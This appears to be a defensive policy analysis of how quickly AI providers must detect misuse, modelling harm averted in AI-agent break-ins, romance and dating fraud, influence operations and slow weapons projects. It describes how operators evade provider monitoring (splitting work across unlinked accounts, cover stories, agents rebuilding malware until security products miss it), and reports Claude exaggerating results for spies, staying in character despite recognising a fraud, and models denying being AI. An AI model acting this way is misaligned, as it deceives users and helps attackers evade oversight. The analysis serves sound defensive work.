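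- A scammer who persuades a victim to approve a payment gets a valid mandate.

AP2 also does not specify who bears any loss or how long each company must keep its records. A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions in real time, but would not expressly require records that link the companies involved. The American standards agency NIST is working on how agents prove their authority, but proposes to start with agents inside organisations and cover consumer agents that shop across several companies later.

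### When the payment itself looks legitimate

Checks made when a payment goes through fail if the criminal has already changed the records those checks rely on. In November 2026, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had led to unauthorised payments at banks, financial firms and companies that handle payments to vendors. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers altered business records or approval relationships and then let the normal payment process run.

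Suppose an intruder's agent replaces a supplier's bank details with those of a money mule. On the due date, the company pays a real invoice for the right amount with all the usual approvals. A spending cap or a signed instruction to pay that supplier might not stop the payment. The company may not discover the theft until the supplier complains, and by then the mule has probably moved the money.

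CERT-In had also reported that, in a campaign against Indian organisations, AI agents cut the time from first access to final impact from days to a few hours. It did not say how much money the unauthorised payments involved, who was responsible, or how much of the work agents did in each theft. Still, at that speed, a payment could go out before a daily review of changed records that might once have caught the attack in time.

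The company can start its hold when a supplier's bank details change instead of when a payment is made. It could refuse to pay the new account for 24 hours and phone the supplier on a number it already had. This would delay only payments to suppliers that had recently changed accounts. The phone call is more important than the hold, because if an intruder changed the details a week before a payment, the 24 hours would already have passed.

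## Can a provider catch AI-run break-ins before the data is gone?

A provider that relies on human investigators will usually be too late to protect the first victim's data in a fast break-in. Intruders using AI agents can copy a company's data within hours, while Anthropic needed ten days to map the espionage campaign of September 2025 and ban the accounts behind it. Investigators are more likely to protect later victims and to shorten espionage that lasts for months.

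### How much of an attack AI runs

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credibly seem to have. In most, AI only assisted a person, but the share in which AI carried out part of the attack has grown quickly.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
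| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

These are counts of published reports, so part of the increase may come from companies looking harder and publishing more. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The database also includes scams with cloned voices and faces, which involve no break-in.

Google's assessment changed within about two months. On 8 September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that the company's threat analysts had not yet seen criminals or spies use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets. When the same analysts published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

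Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that the analysts found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. The system examines software updates to work out which flaws they fix, writes attacks on computers that lack the update, and tries them without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, though Google did not say how many organisations the operator had breached. Intruders used a second system, CAIRN, against targets that included the American aerospace sector.

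These systems still make mistakes. Google reports that some of the attacks they write don't work. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results in the 2025 espionage campaign. Its output included passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The spies had to check this output, which slowed them down a little.

### What each side sees

The provider and the victim see different parts of an intrusion, and the victim's chances of undoing it shrink as it proceeds.

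| Stage | What the provider can see | What the victim can see | What the victim can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | An agent studying a target, perhaps for a security test | Scans, among many harmless ones | There is no damage yet |
| Entry | An attempt to get in, and whether it worked | A login that may look normal | The access, by closing the account or fixing the flaw |
| Spread | An agent collecting passwords and trying them on more systems | Unusual logins between its own machines | The access, by replacing passwords and rebuilding machines |
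| Theft | An agent copying and sorting records | A large outgoing transfer, if anyone checks | Very little, except that it can replace stolen passwords |
| Destruction | Commands that delete or encrypt files | Systems that stop working | The files, if clean backups survive |
| Extortion | Perhaps a draft of the demand, often nothing | The demand | Some of the damage from publication, by warning the people affected |

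A provider can see an AI-run break-in before anyone else, but its evidence is weakest at that stage because a paid security tester's agent does much the same things during reconnaissance and entry. The evidence gets stronger as the agent collects passwords and sorts stolen records, but by then the victim has less left to protect. A provider can also see one user's agent move through several companies, which no company can see from its own network alone.

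Victims often miss the visible signs of a break-in. In the six-hour operation that SiliconANGLE describes, the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and launched the agents from there, so the traffic came from that organisation's own addresses and looked legitimate.

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Victims discovered 52% of them on their own, outsiders told them about another 34%, and the attackers told them about the remaining 14%. The attackers' share was 44% in cases of ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. Victims who first learn of a theft from an extortion demand learn of it too late to stop the data from being taken.

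In the 2025 spying operation, a person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. A provider could have used these pauses to catch the break-in, but the approvals took only minutes, so they added little time unless the operator was away.

### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) measures breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another system. For criminals, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives the time to data theft in more than 750 cases. In the fastest quarter of cases, it was 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier.

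Anthropic's September 2026 report adds timings for attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. The attackers, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They carried out the three-hour cloud takeover mentioned earlier. One affiliate broke into a software company and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the cloud accounts of over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

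| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group passes access to another, median | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Criminals move to a second system, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Data theft begins, fastest quarter of cases | 72 minutes | KBI.Media |
| One stolen token leads to control of a cloud environment | About 3 hours | Anthropic |
| Agents steal thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours | SiliconANGLE |
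| Agents copy over 2,100 sets of tokens | About 34 hours | Anthropic |
| Victims discover an intrusion, median | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Victims discover espionage, median | 122 days | Mandiant |

The first row matters most for account bans. In 2022, the median time between a break-in and a second group getting access was more than eight hours, because intruders often sold access on criminal markets. Now many intruders break in on behalf of a partner and install the partner's tools straight away. If only the first group used an agent, banning that group's account does not remove the second group's access.

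The figures from security companies mostly describe break-ins by people rather than agents. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blamed most of them on ordinary human and system failures. Human intruders were therefore already too fast for a slow investigation. Agents let one operator attack many more victims at that speed.

Incident responders also mainly see attacks that got past the first defences, so their medians don't describe intruders whom a victim blocked at once.

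### The timings in the test

Under the exponential assumptions used earlier, the chance of stopping a harm depends on the mean time to harm and the provider's mean latency. The table treats each reported time as a mean, although most come from single cases.

| Time to harm | Chance with 10-day latency | Chance with 24-hour latency | Chance with 1-hour latency | Latency needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
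| 72 minutes | 0.5% | 5% | 55% | 8 minutes |
| 3 hours | 1% | 11% | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 6 hours | 2% | 20% | 86% | 40 minutes |
| 34 hours | 12% | 59% | 97% | 3 hours 47 minutes |

Ten days is a rough estimate of Anthropic's latency in 2025. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some of the spies lost access sooner. But the ten days began when Anthropic detected the campaign, and it has not published how long the spies had been active before then.

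The times to harm understate how long a provider has to catch a break-in, because most of them start when the intruder gets in and leave out the earlier reconnaissance, which a provider might see. The two sequences from the 2025 campaign described earlier would together take three to ten hours, plus any time between them. If an attack takes 6.5 hours on average, the chance of stopping it is 87% with a latency of one hour and 21% with a latency of 24 hours.

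An investigator who acts within an hour of the first sign of a break-in has a fairly good chance of saving the first victim's data, but one who starts the next morning has little chance. An hour is very little time to tell a thief from a security tester. Automatically blocking the agent's next request would be fast enough, but it would also stop some testers.

Attackers may also adapt to defenders' response times. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

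### Sparing later victims

A provider that misses the first theft may still interrupt the campaign. If the ShinyHunters affiliate copied tokens at an even rate over the 34 hours, it took about 62 sets an hour. Cutting off the agent after ten hours would have saved about 70% of the sets, if the affiliate could not continue without it.

The same reasoning applies to whole organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating one method that had worked. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a ban after one day would have spared about 22 companies, and a ban after ten days would have spared none. The French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations over about a month. On the same assumption, a ban after ten days would have spared about 28, though an attacker with a supply of stolen keys could soon have resumed.

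Catching a campaign after ten days is therefore useless if it lasts four days, but quite useful if it lasts a month. Anthropic attributes the faster pace to agents, which can attack several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. If more criminals work this way, campaigns that once took weeks may finish before investigators understand the first case.

Providers have more time to catch espionage, because the harm continues for as long as the spies stay inside. Victims in Mandiant's espionage cases took a median of 122 days to notice. A warning on day ten would end such an intrusion 112 days sooner, if the victim could then remove the intruder. In the 2025 campaign, the spies had apparently passed their access to other teams, so a provider could end the intrusions sooner by warning the victims but not by banning the spies' accounts.

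The provider's records can also help the victim clean up. Mandiant found that intrusions with one especially stealthy tool lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time such a victim notices, it can no longer trace how the intruder got in, but an agent's history may show how. In the 2025 spying campaign, Claude kept notes on the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and how far each attack had got. Those notes let the operators resume after an interruption, and an investigator could use them to tell a victim which accounts to close.

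Sometimes a provider catches attackers while they are still building their tools. A group with suspected links to China used Google's Gemini model to design a system that would automate the early steps of a break-in. According to SiliconANGLE, Google disabled the assets involved while the group was trying to build it. Providers are less likely to catch attackers who run the model themselves. Another group with suspected links to China appears to have installed freely downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could see its requests.

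### Stolen data and locked files

Some of the harm from a single theft can be easier to reverse than the rest. In one of their more serious thefts, the ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. Banks can cancel and reissue the cards, but people generally keep a national identifier for life, so that part of the disclosure is close to permanent.

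Stolen passwords and tokens are easier to deal with because the owner can cancel them. But the affiliates also created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access when the victims replaced the stolen ones. Someone has to find and remove these new credentials too.

Files that extortionists have encrypted are in principle the easiest to recover, because the owner can restore them from a backup. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now seek out and delete backups, and attack the systems that control logins and virtual machines, so that the victim must pay or rebuild from nothing. The French-speaking activist instead tampered with a victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would let the intruder back in.

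Suppose an attack costs a company $1 million, of which $600,000 comes from encrypted systems and $400,000 from leaked customer records. If backups recover 90% of the loss from encrypted systems, after the cost of restoring them, the company gets back $540,000, a recovery share of 0.54. If the attackers have destroyed the backups, the recovery share is zero. Late detection is therefore about half as bad for a company whose backups survive as for one whose backups are destroyed.

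Mandiant advises companies to keep a separate recovery environment, with copies of their login systems and backup catalogues that are offline or that nobody can alter. A provider cannot set one up for the victim or tell from an agent's requests whether the victim has one, so it should not assume that a destructive attack is reversible.

### The race to use new flaws

Many intruders get in through flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the victim has not yet patched. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks that CrowdStrike observed on flaws with public exploit code came within 48 hours of the code's release (*Threat Hunting Report*, 2026). A company that installs updates weekly would, on average, be exposed for longer than that.

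Other figures suggest that attackers move more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck, the research firm behind that number, found in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that attackers had used 23% of exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.

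The two companies count different things. CrowdStrike counts attacks, so one popular flaw can make up a large part of the total, and it includes only flaws whose exploit code anyone can download. VulnCheck counts each exploited flaw once. Early activity also includes a lot of testing. After the disclosure of one Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike recorded in the first day related to people trying out the public code. But a group linked to Belarus was using the flaw within just over 20 hours.

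AI seems to be speeding up attacks on known software flaws more than the discovery of new ones. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts attribute the rise to quick attacks on selected high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in flaws unknown to the software's maker. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after an update than to search for new flaws.

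That comparison is an early sign that a provider can see, but defenders also make it when deciding which updates are urgent. Infosecurity Magazine also quotes a researcher, Garrity, who thinks frontier models currently do more to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Blocking the work for everyone could therefore leave more systems unpatched.

### Exploits that outlast the account

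Finding unknown flaws takes longer, which gives the provider more time. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, had Claude search for flaws around the clock, even while its operators were away. One automated search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. The group also tested exploits on its own copies of the products, so the provider could see weeks of activity before some of the exploits could reach a victim.

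But a finished exploit works without the model. If the group builds exploits at a steady rate of twelve in 30 days, a ban on day ten leaves it with four, and a ban on day five leaves it with two.

These numbers probably overstate what the group could use, since Anthropic calls the flaws possible and some may not have led to a working attack. The rest are more worrying because the group's main research target was a security product that companies install to detect intruders. An exploit for such a product could give an attacker more time inside a company's systems before the company notices.

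The provider can make finished exploits less useful by reporting its investigators' findings to the software's maker. Once the maker issues a fix, the exploits stop working on every machine that installs the fix. This depends on the provider's records containing enough detail, and on the maker's customers updating before someone attacks them.

Companies other than the model's provider can also find the flaw an attacker plans to use. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 Google discovered that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for an unknown flaw, and that it helped the affected vendor before the criminals could carry out a planned mass attack. Google did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. It detected the exploit by searching for the flaw rather than by watching the criminals' account.

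### Malware that agents rebuild

When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malicious software, attackers normally have to change it before they can safely use it again. GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group, used AI agents to automate this work. The agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, kept modifying and rebuilding it until the products no longer did. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

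The formula for repeated bans also applies to operators trying to evade security products. Suppose the products take ten days to recognise each new version. If the operators need five days to rebuild it by hand after each detection, they have a working version 67% of the time. If an agent rebuilds it in three hours, they have one 99% of the time.

The group had its malware block security updates on some victims' machines, so those machines never received new detection rules, however quickly security companies wrote them.

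Anthropic says only that attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how long a rebuild took. Changing a program's code also doesn't necessarily hide what the program does. Matthews notes that autonomous hacking tools often leave recognisable traces, and a detection based on an intruder's behaviour may still work after several rebuilds.

This automation also makes the group more dependent on the agent. A ban interrupts the repairs, though it does not remove malware already on victims' machines. In the example, if the operators had to rebuild by hand again, the share of time they had a working version would fall from 99% to 67%. If they could switch to another model that took a day per rebuild, it would fall only to 91%.

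## How much does late detection save when harm builds up victim by victim?

Scams, spam and propaganda campaigns do more harm as they reach more people. A provider that recognises one of these operations late has failed the people already reached, but it can still protect everyone the operation would have reached later.

### The share that late detection saves

Suppose an operation does the same amount of harm every day and would run for N days if nobody stopped it. If the provider stops it after L days, then:

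Share of harm averted = 1 − L ÷ N

If a scam would harm people at a steady rate for 200 days and the provider stops it 20 days after the harm begins, the ban averts 90% of the harm. Halving that latency to ten days would raise the share averted by only five percentage points, to 95%.

Nobody observes N, because the ban ends the operation before anyone learns how long it would have lasted. If the scammers had planned to close down after 40 days, the same ban would have averted only 50% of the harm.

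The 90% reduction also depends on harm building up at a steady rate and on the operator not returning after the ban. The table keeps the 200 days and the ban on day 20 but changes those two assumptions.

| Pattern of harm | Share averted |
|---|---|
| Steady | 90% |
| Heaviest at the start, then fading with a mean lifetime of 20 days | 37% |
| Steady, but the operator returns three days after every ban | 12% |
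| Growing at an even pace from zero | 99% |

The second row could describe scammers who work through a fixed list of phone numbers and find most of their victims early. If the daily harm fades exponentially, the share of harm still to come after L days is e^(−L ÷ 20), or 37% on day 20. Faster detection helps much more here, since a ban on day 10 would avert 61% of the harm.

In the third row, the provider takes another 20 days to catch the operator after each return, so the operator is active on 176 of the 200 days. The last row could describe an operation that recruits its audience gradually and has done only 1% of its harm by day 20.

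### Deception that no single conversation reveals

In April 2026 a China-based app studio, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, was using Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and generated about 2.36 million messages. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to gig workers, who made video calls and followed users on social media to ease suspicion. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more.

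The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any exchange. The same flirtatious message is harmless if the recipient has chosen to chat with an AI character, but part of a fraud if they think they are writing to a real person. The evidence of fraud was in the advertising, the payments and the thousands of personas under one operator.

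In a few sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. In some of them, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Filters that check the text of conversations do no better. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with a victim and steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Three widely used filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues. These harmless-looking conversations are also effective. In a small week-long experiment, 22 people each chatted with a human and an AI agent, believing both were human. They complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the human's.

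A provider can detect fraud from many conversations even when no single one reveals it. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI personas dodge a request for a video call in 2% of conversations on legitimate companion apps and 6% on fraudulent ones. One dodge is weak evidence of fraud, but across 1,000 conversations the provider would expect about 20 dodges from a legitimate app and 60 from a fraudulent one, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

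An operator can hide that gap by splitting the conversations among accounts. If it uses 100 accounts that the provider cannot link, each account has ten conversations, with an average of 0.2 dodges in the honest case and 0.6 in the fraudulent one, too few to tell the two apart. The dating studio used many throwaway accounts and Chinese resellers that rotated its access. At its scale, it would reach 1,000 conversations in less than a day, so most of the delay in catching such an operator probably comes from linking its accounts.

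Providers could also set a rule in advance that models must admit to being AI when a user sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major vendors posed as humans and denied being AI. The rule would make this fraud harder, and the model wouldn't have to recognise the fraud to follow it. But role-play apps would need some way to tell a sincere question from part of the story, and the studio could have got around the rule by handing suspicious users to its gig workers.

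Scammers' office work is sometimes clearer evidence of fraud than their conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a Cambodian operation that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. It advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men, greeted them with a flirtatious chatbot, and moved them to Telegram, where staff pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. A few people in the network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. A single request of either kind is enough to start an investigation.

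### How far propaganda spreads

The harm from propaganda is harder to count, because an operation can publish thousands of articles that nobody reads. Researchers also can't measure changes in opinion while a campaign is running. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) therefore proposed rating influence operations by how far their content spreads beyond the communities where the operators first placed it. Anthropic and OpenAI use this scale.

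| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, within one community | Chinese-origin cartoons about American tariffs |
| Two | New communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | About 70 fake news sites |
| Three | New communities on several platforms | A Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank |
| Four | Mainstream media | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic |
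| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Hacked Democratic Party emails that led to resignations in 2016 |

An operation's rating can rise or fall over time. Nimmo considers timely exposure crucial at Category Three, because stories that spread that widely tend to reach the press soon afterwards. An operation that climbs the scale does most of its harm late, as in the last row of the first table, so a provider that catches it in the lower categories may prevent nearly all of that harm.

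The fake news sites belonged to GTG-54002, an operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operation used Claude to write stories and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 fake X accounts promoted them.

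Each rewrite looked like ordinary editing. The coordination became visible on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Shared hosting then helped investigators connect the sites to a single operator.

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least eleven weeks after that sign. Anthropic still describes the disruption as early, because most of the articles it identified had attracted little engagement. The long delay did little harm here because the network had hardly any readers to mislead.

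The radio operation, GTG-04001, already had an audience. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce pro-Russian and anti-French material that Radio Lengo Songo broadcast every day. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative group whose tip led Anthropic to the account.

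Banning that user cut off access to Claude, but the station stayed on the air. Suppose the station could produce 70% as much propaganda without Claude. A ban that removes Claude for nine tenths of the period would then avert 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, of the total. It would avert 90% if the station could produce no propaganda without Claude.

Claude did refuse one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user then switched to claims from anonymous sources. Unlike the daily scripts, this request was obviously dangerous, and the harm to someone whom security forces detain or kill does not build up gradually. Refusing such a request works much better than banning the user later.

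### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's reports from 2026 show a similar gap between output and audience. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns of probable Chinese origin, one about tariffs and technology and the other about data centres and electricity bills. Neither gained much authentic engagement, and OpenAI placed the tariff campaign in Category One.

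OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank. Of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Most of the operation's social media posts had few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

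An operation can receive a higher rating without having a larger audience. Facebook posts from an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina typically attracted fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles. A pro-Russian operation in Africa received the same rating after news sites there published commentary by "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who does not seem to exist.

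In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but a later status report from the same user indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The user also wrote that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. On one platform, the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found had 108 views.

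These low figures come from operations that the companies caught and chose to report, so they may not be typical. A campaign that won a large audience without anyone noticing its use of AI would not be among them.

The scale also misses some kinds of harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but has limits for others. For example, Anthropic assigned Category Two to an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Its operators had Claude imitate a real activist in live political conversations with the activist's contacts. They also profiled people inside Iran by city, occupation and arrest history. A few private conversations can put someone in danger even if the content never spreads.

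### Content that spreads within hours

A provider that takes 20 days to detect misuse may still prevent much of the harm from a long scam, but a social media post can reach most of its audience in a day. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) examined Facebook posts by 2,551 American news sources around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Posts received 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours.

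Posts removed before the riot had been up for a median of 21 hours, and removing them prevented only 21% of their predicted engagement. Six days after the riot, Facebook began to remove older posts, which prevented less than 1% of their predicted engagement. Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a particular post, but the delay has the same effect either way.

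The formula for fading harm gives a result close to the measured figure. If engagement fades exponentially and 90% of it arrives within 30 hours, its mean lifetime is about 13 hours, and 20% is still to come after 21 hours. The match is partly luck, since the measured figure combines posts that disappeared at different times.

On the same curve, removal after 24 hours prevents 16% of engagement, and removal after seven days prevents almost none. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) notes that laws in countries such as Germany and Austria set a 24-hour deadline for removing obviously illegal content and a seven-day deadline for other illegal content. Illegal content may spread at a different pace from news, but a week is a long time for anything that spreads this way.

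An AI provider can sometimes act earlier than a social network, because it sees the material while the operator is still preparing it. That advantage disappears if the operator stockpiles material. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political stories and had software that scheduled the resulting YouTube videos a month ahead. Suppose such an operator has 30 days of videos waiting when the provider bans the accounts on day 20. The videos keep appearing until day 50, so in a 200-day operation the ban averts 75% of the harm instead of 90%. A warning to YouTube could recover the difference, and in the Bangladesh case Anthropic shared its findings with the platforms.

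### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a romance scam would take $100,000 from each of 100 people over 200 days. A ban on day 20 saves 90 of them and $9 million, but ten people have already lost their savings and may never get them back. The formula gives the same result for a spam campaign that would take $10 from each of a million people. The total is the same and a ban at the same point prevents 90% of the loss, but nobody is ruined by losing $10. Actual romance-baiting is like the first case, since Gressel and colleagues report that victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

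The provider has some extra time to catch these scams, because scammers usually spend weeks or months building trust before they ask for large sums. If that takes 30 days, a ban on day 20 comes before anyone has made a large payment.

The ban may still not save the victims who already trust the scammer. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built relationships with them before handing them to senior staff, who took the money. If an agent did the earlier work, senior staff might still be able to take the money after the agent was banned. Someone therefore also has to warn the victims. The provider may know who they are, since the "Date Bait" scammers used ChatGPT to generate a status report that identified each victim.

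Reach can be as uneven as financial loss. A Russian-linked user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57, probably because the first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827. Suppose one post accounts for nearly all of an operation's reach and is equally likely to appear on any of its 200 days. A ban on day 20 still prevents 90% of the harm on average, but it has a 90% chance of preventing nearly all of it and a 10% chance of preventing almost none.

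An operator can time a disinformation campaign around an election. If the campaign starts ten days before the vote and releases a false story on the last evening, banning its accounts on day 20 does nothing to protect that vote, even if they would otherwise have run for 200 days, and voters who learn the truth afterwards cannot vote again.

Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to produce articles, amplified fabricated claims about the country's president, Maia Sandu. Anthropic banned the account at least two months after the vote, judging by the period its report covers. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and Anthropic does not claim that the material affected the result. If it had, a ban after the vote could not have undone it. When an election date is known in advance,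 a provider can arrange for staff to review flags about candidates within hours during the final weeks, when late detection does the most harm.

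## Does long preparation give time to step in?

Some attacks take weeks, months or years to prepare. Making a biological weapon takes expertise, materials, equipment and tests, and a would-be shooter usually has to choose a target and get a gun. A provider that takes ten days to recognise misuse will therefore often do so before the attack. But if the attacker no longer needs the model by then, closing the account won't stop the attack, and only people outside the company can still step in.

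### Many steps, many chances to notice

The hopeful argument rests on the number of steps. At each one, the provider, a supplier, a colleague or a relative might notice that something is wrong. Suppose a project has n steps and someone notices each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that every step goes unnoticed is (1 − q)^n, so:

Chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

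If a project takes ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%. If noticing one step is enough to catch a project, they would catch 89% of projects. Even with only a 5% chance per step, they would catch 40%.

Someone must also notice early enough for the authorities to respond. If a response takes as long as the last three steps, they must notice one of the first seven, and the chance of noticing in time falls from 89% to 79%.

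Older cases suggest that attackers often leave both time to step in and warning signs. In 2018 the FBI published a study of 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Where the FBI could establish the timing, 77% had spent at least a week planning, and 46% had spent at least a week on practical preparations. On average, other people had noticed four or five worrying behaviours in each attacker, but someone reported the behaviour to the police in only 41% of cases. The study covers only attackers who went ahead, so it leaves out any plots that such reports stopped.

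Biological projects can take years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began working on biological weapons in 1990, and in 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. They infected nobody because their strain was harmless. Neighbours complained about the smell, but officials could not get inside, and outsiders learned what the cult had released only after police arrested its leaders in 1995. The formula would count those complaints as a detection, although nobody outside the cult knew at the time that it was spraying anthrax.

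These attackers worked without AI, and similar projects may now take less time.

### One disguise can cover every step

The 89% figure holds only if the steps are independent, and often they are not. If a researcher mentions a respectable affiliation to the AI provider, the equipment supplier and the funding agency, all three will be less suspicious for the same reason.

Suppose half of all dangerous projects are careless, and defenders have a 40% chance of noticing each of their steps. The other half have cover stories so good that defenders notice nothing. The average chance per step is still 20%, but defenders catch 99% of the careless projects and none of the others, or about 50% overall. More steps cannot raise the total above 50%. Whenever some projects are better hidden than others, a calculation from the average q overstates the chance of detection.

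Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people. Most of its researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Employees who didn't know the programme's purpose couldn't reveal it, so fewer people could have leaked it than the size of the staff suggests.

The company also investigated a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers of goods with civilian and military uses. The manager's emails described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation and hid the end user. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches all looked routine. The same false description could mislead Claude's provider and every supplier that received an email.

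More steps also mean more false alarms. Suppose one research project in 1,000 is dangerous, and each of the ten steps in a harmless project has a 1% chance of looking suspicious. A harmless project then has about a 10% chance of raising at least one alarm. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 projects if defenders had a 20% chance of noticing each step of a dangerous one.

| Rule for opening an investigation | Dangerous projects caught, out of 100 | Harmless projects investigated |
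|---|---|---|
| One suspicious step | 89 | About 9,550 |
| Two suspicious steps | 62 | About 430 |

Waiting for a second sign cuts the number of harmless projects flagged for each dangerous one from more than a hundred to about seven. Defenders have time to wait during a slow project, but not during a three-hour break-in. Somebody also has to connect the two signs, which is difficult when a user works through several accounts or companies.

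Even a search that starts with suspicious institutions finds mostly harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

### The help can end long before the harm

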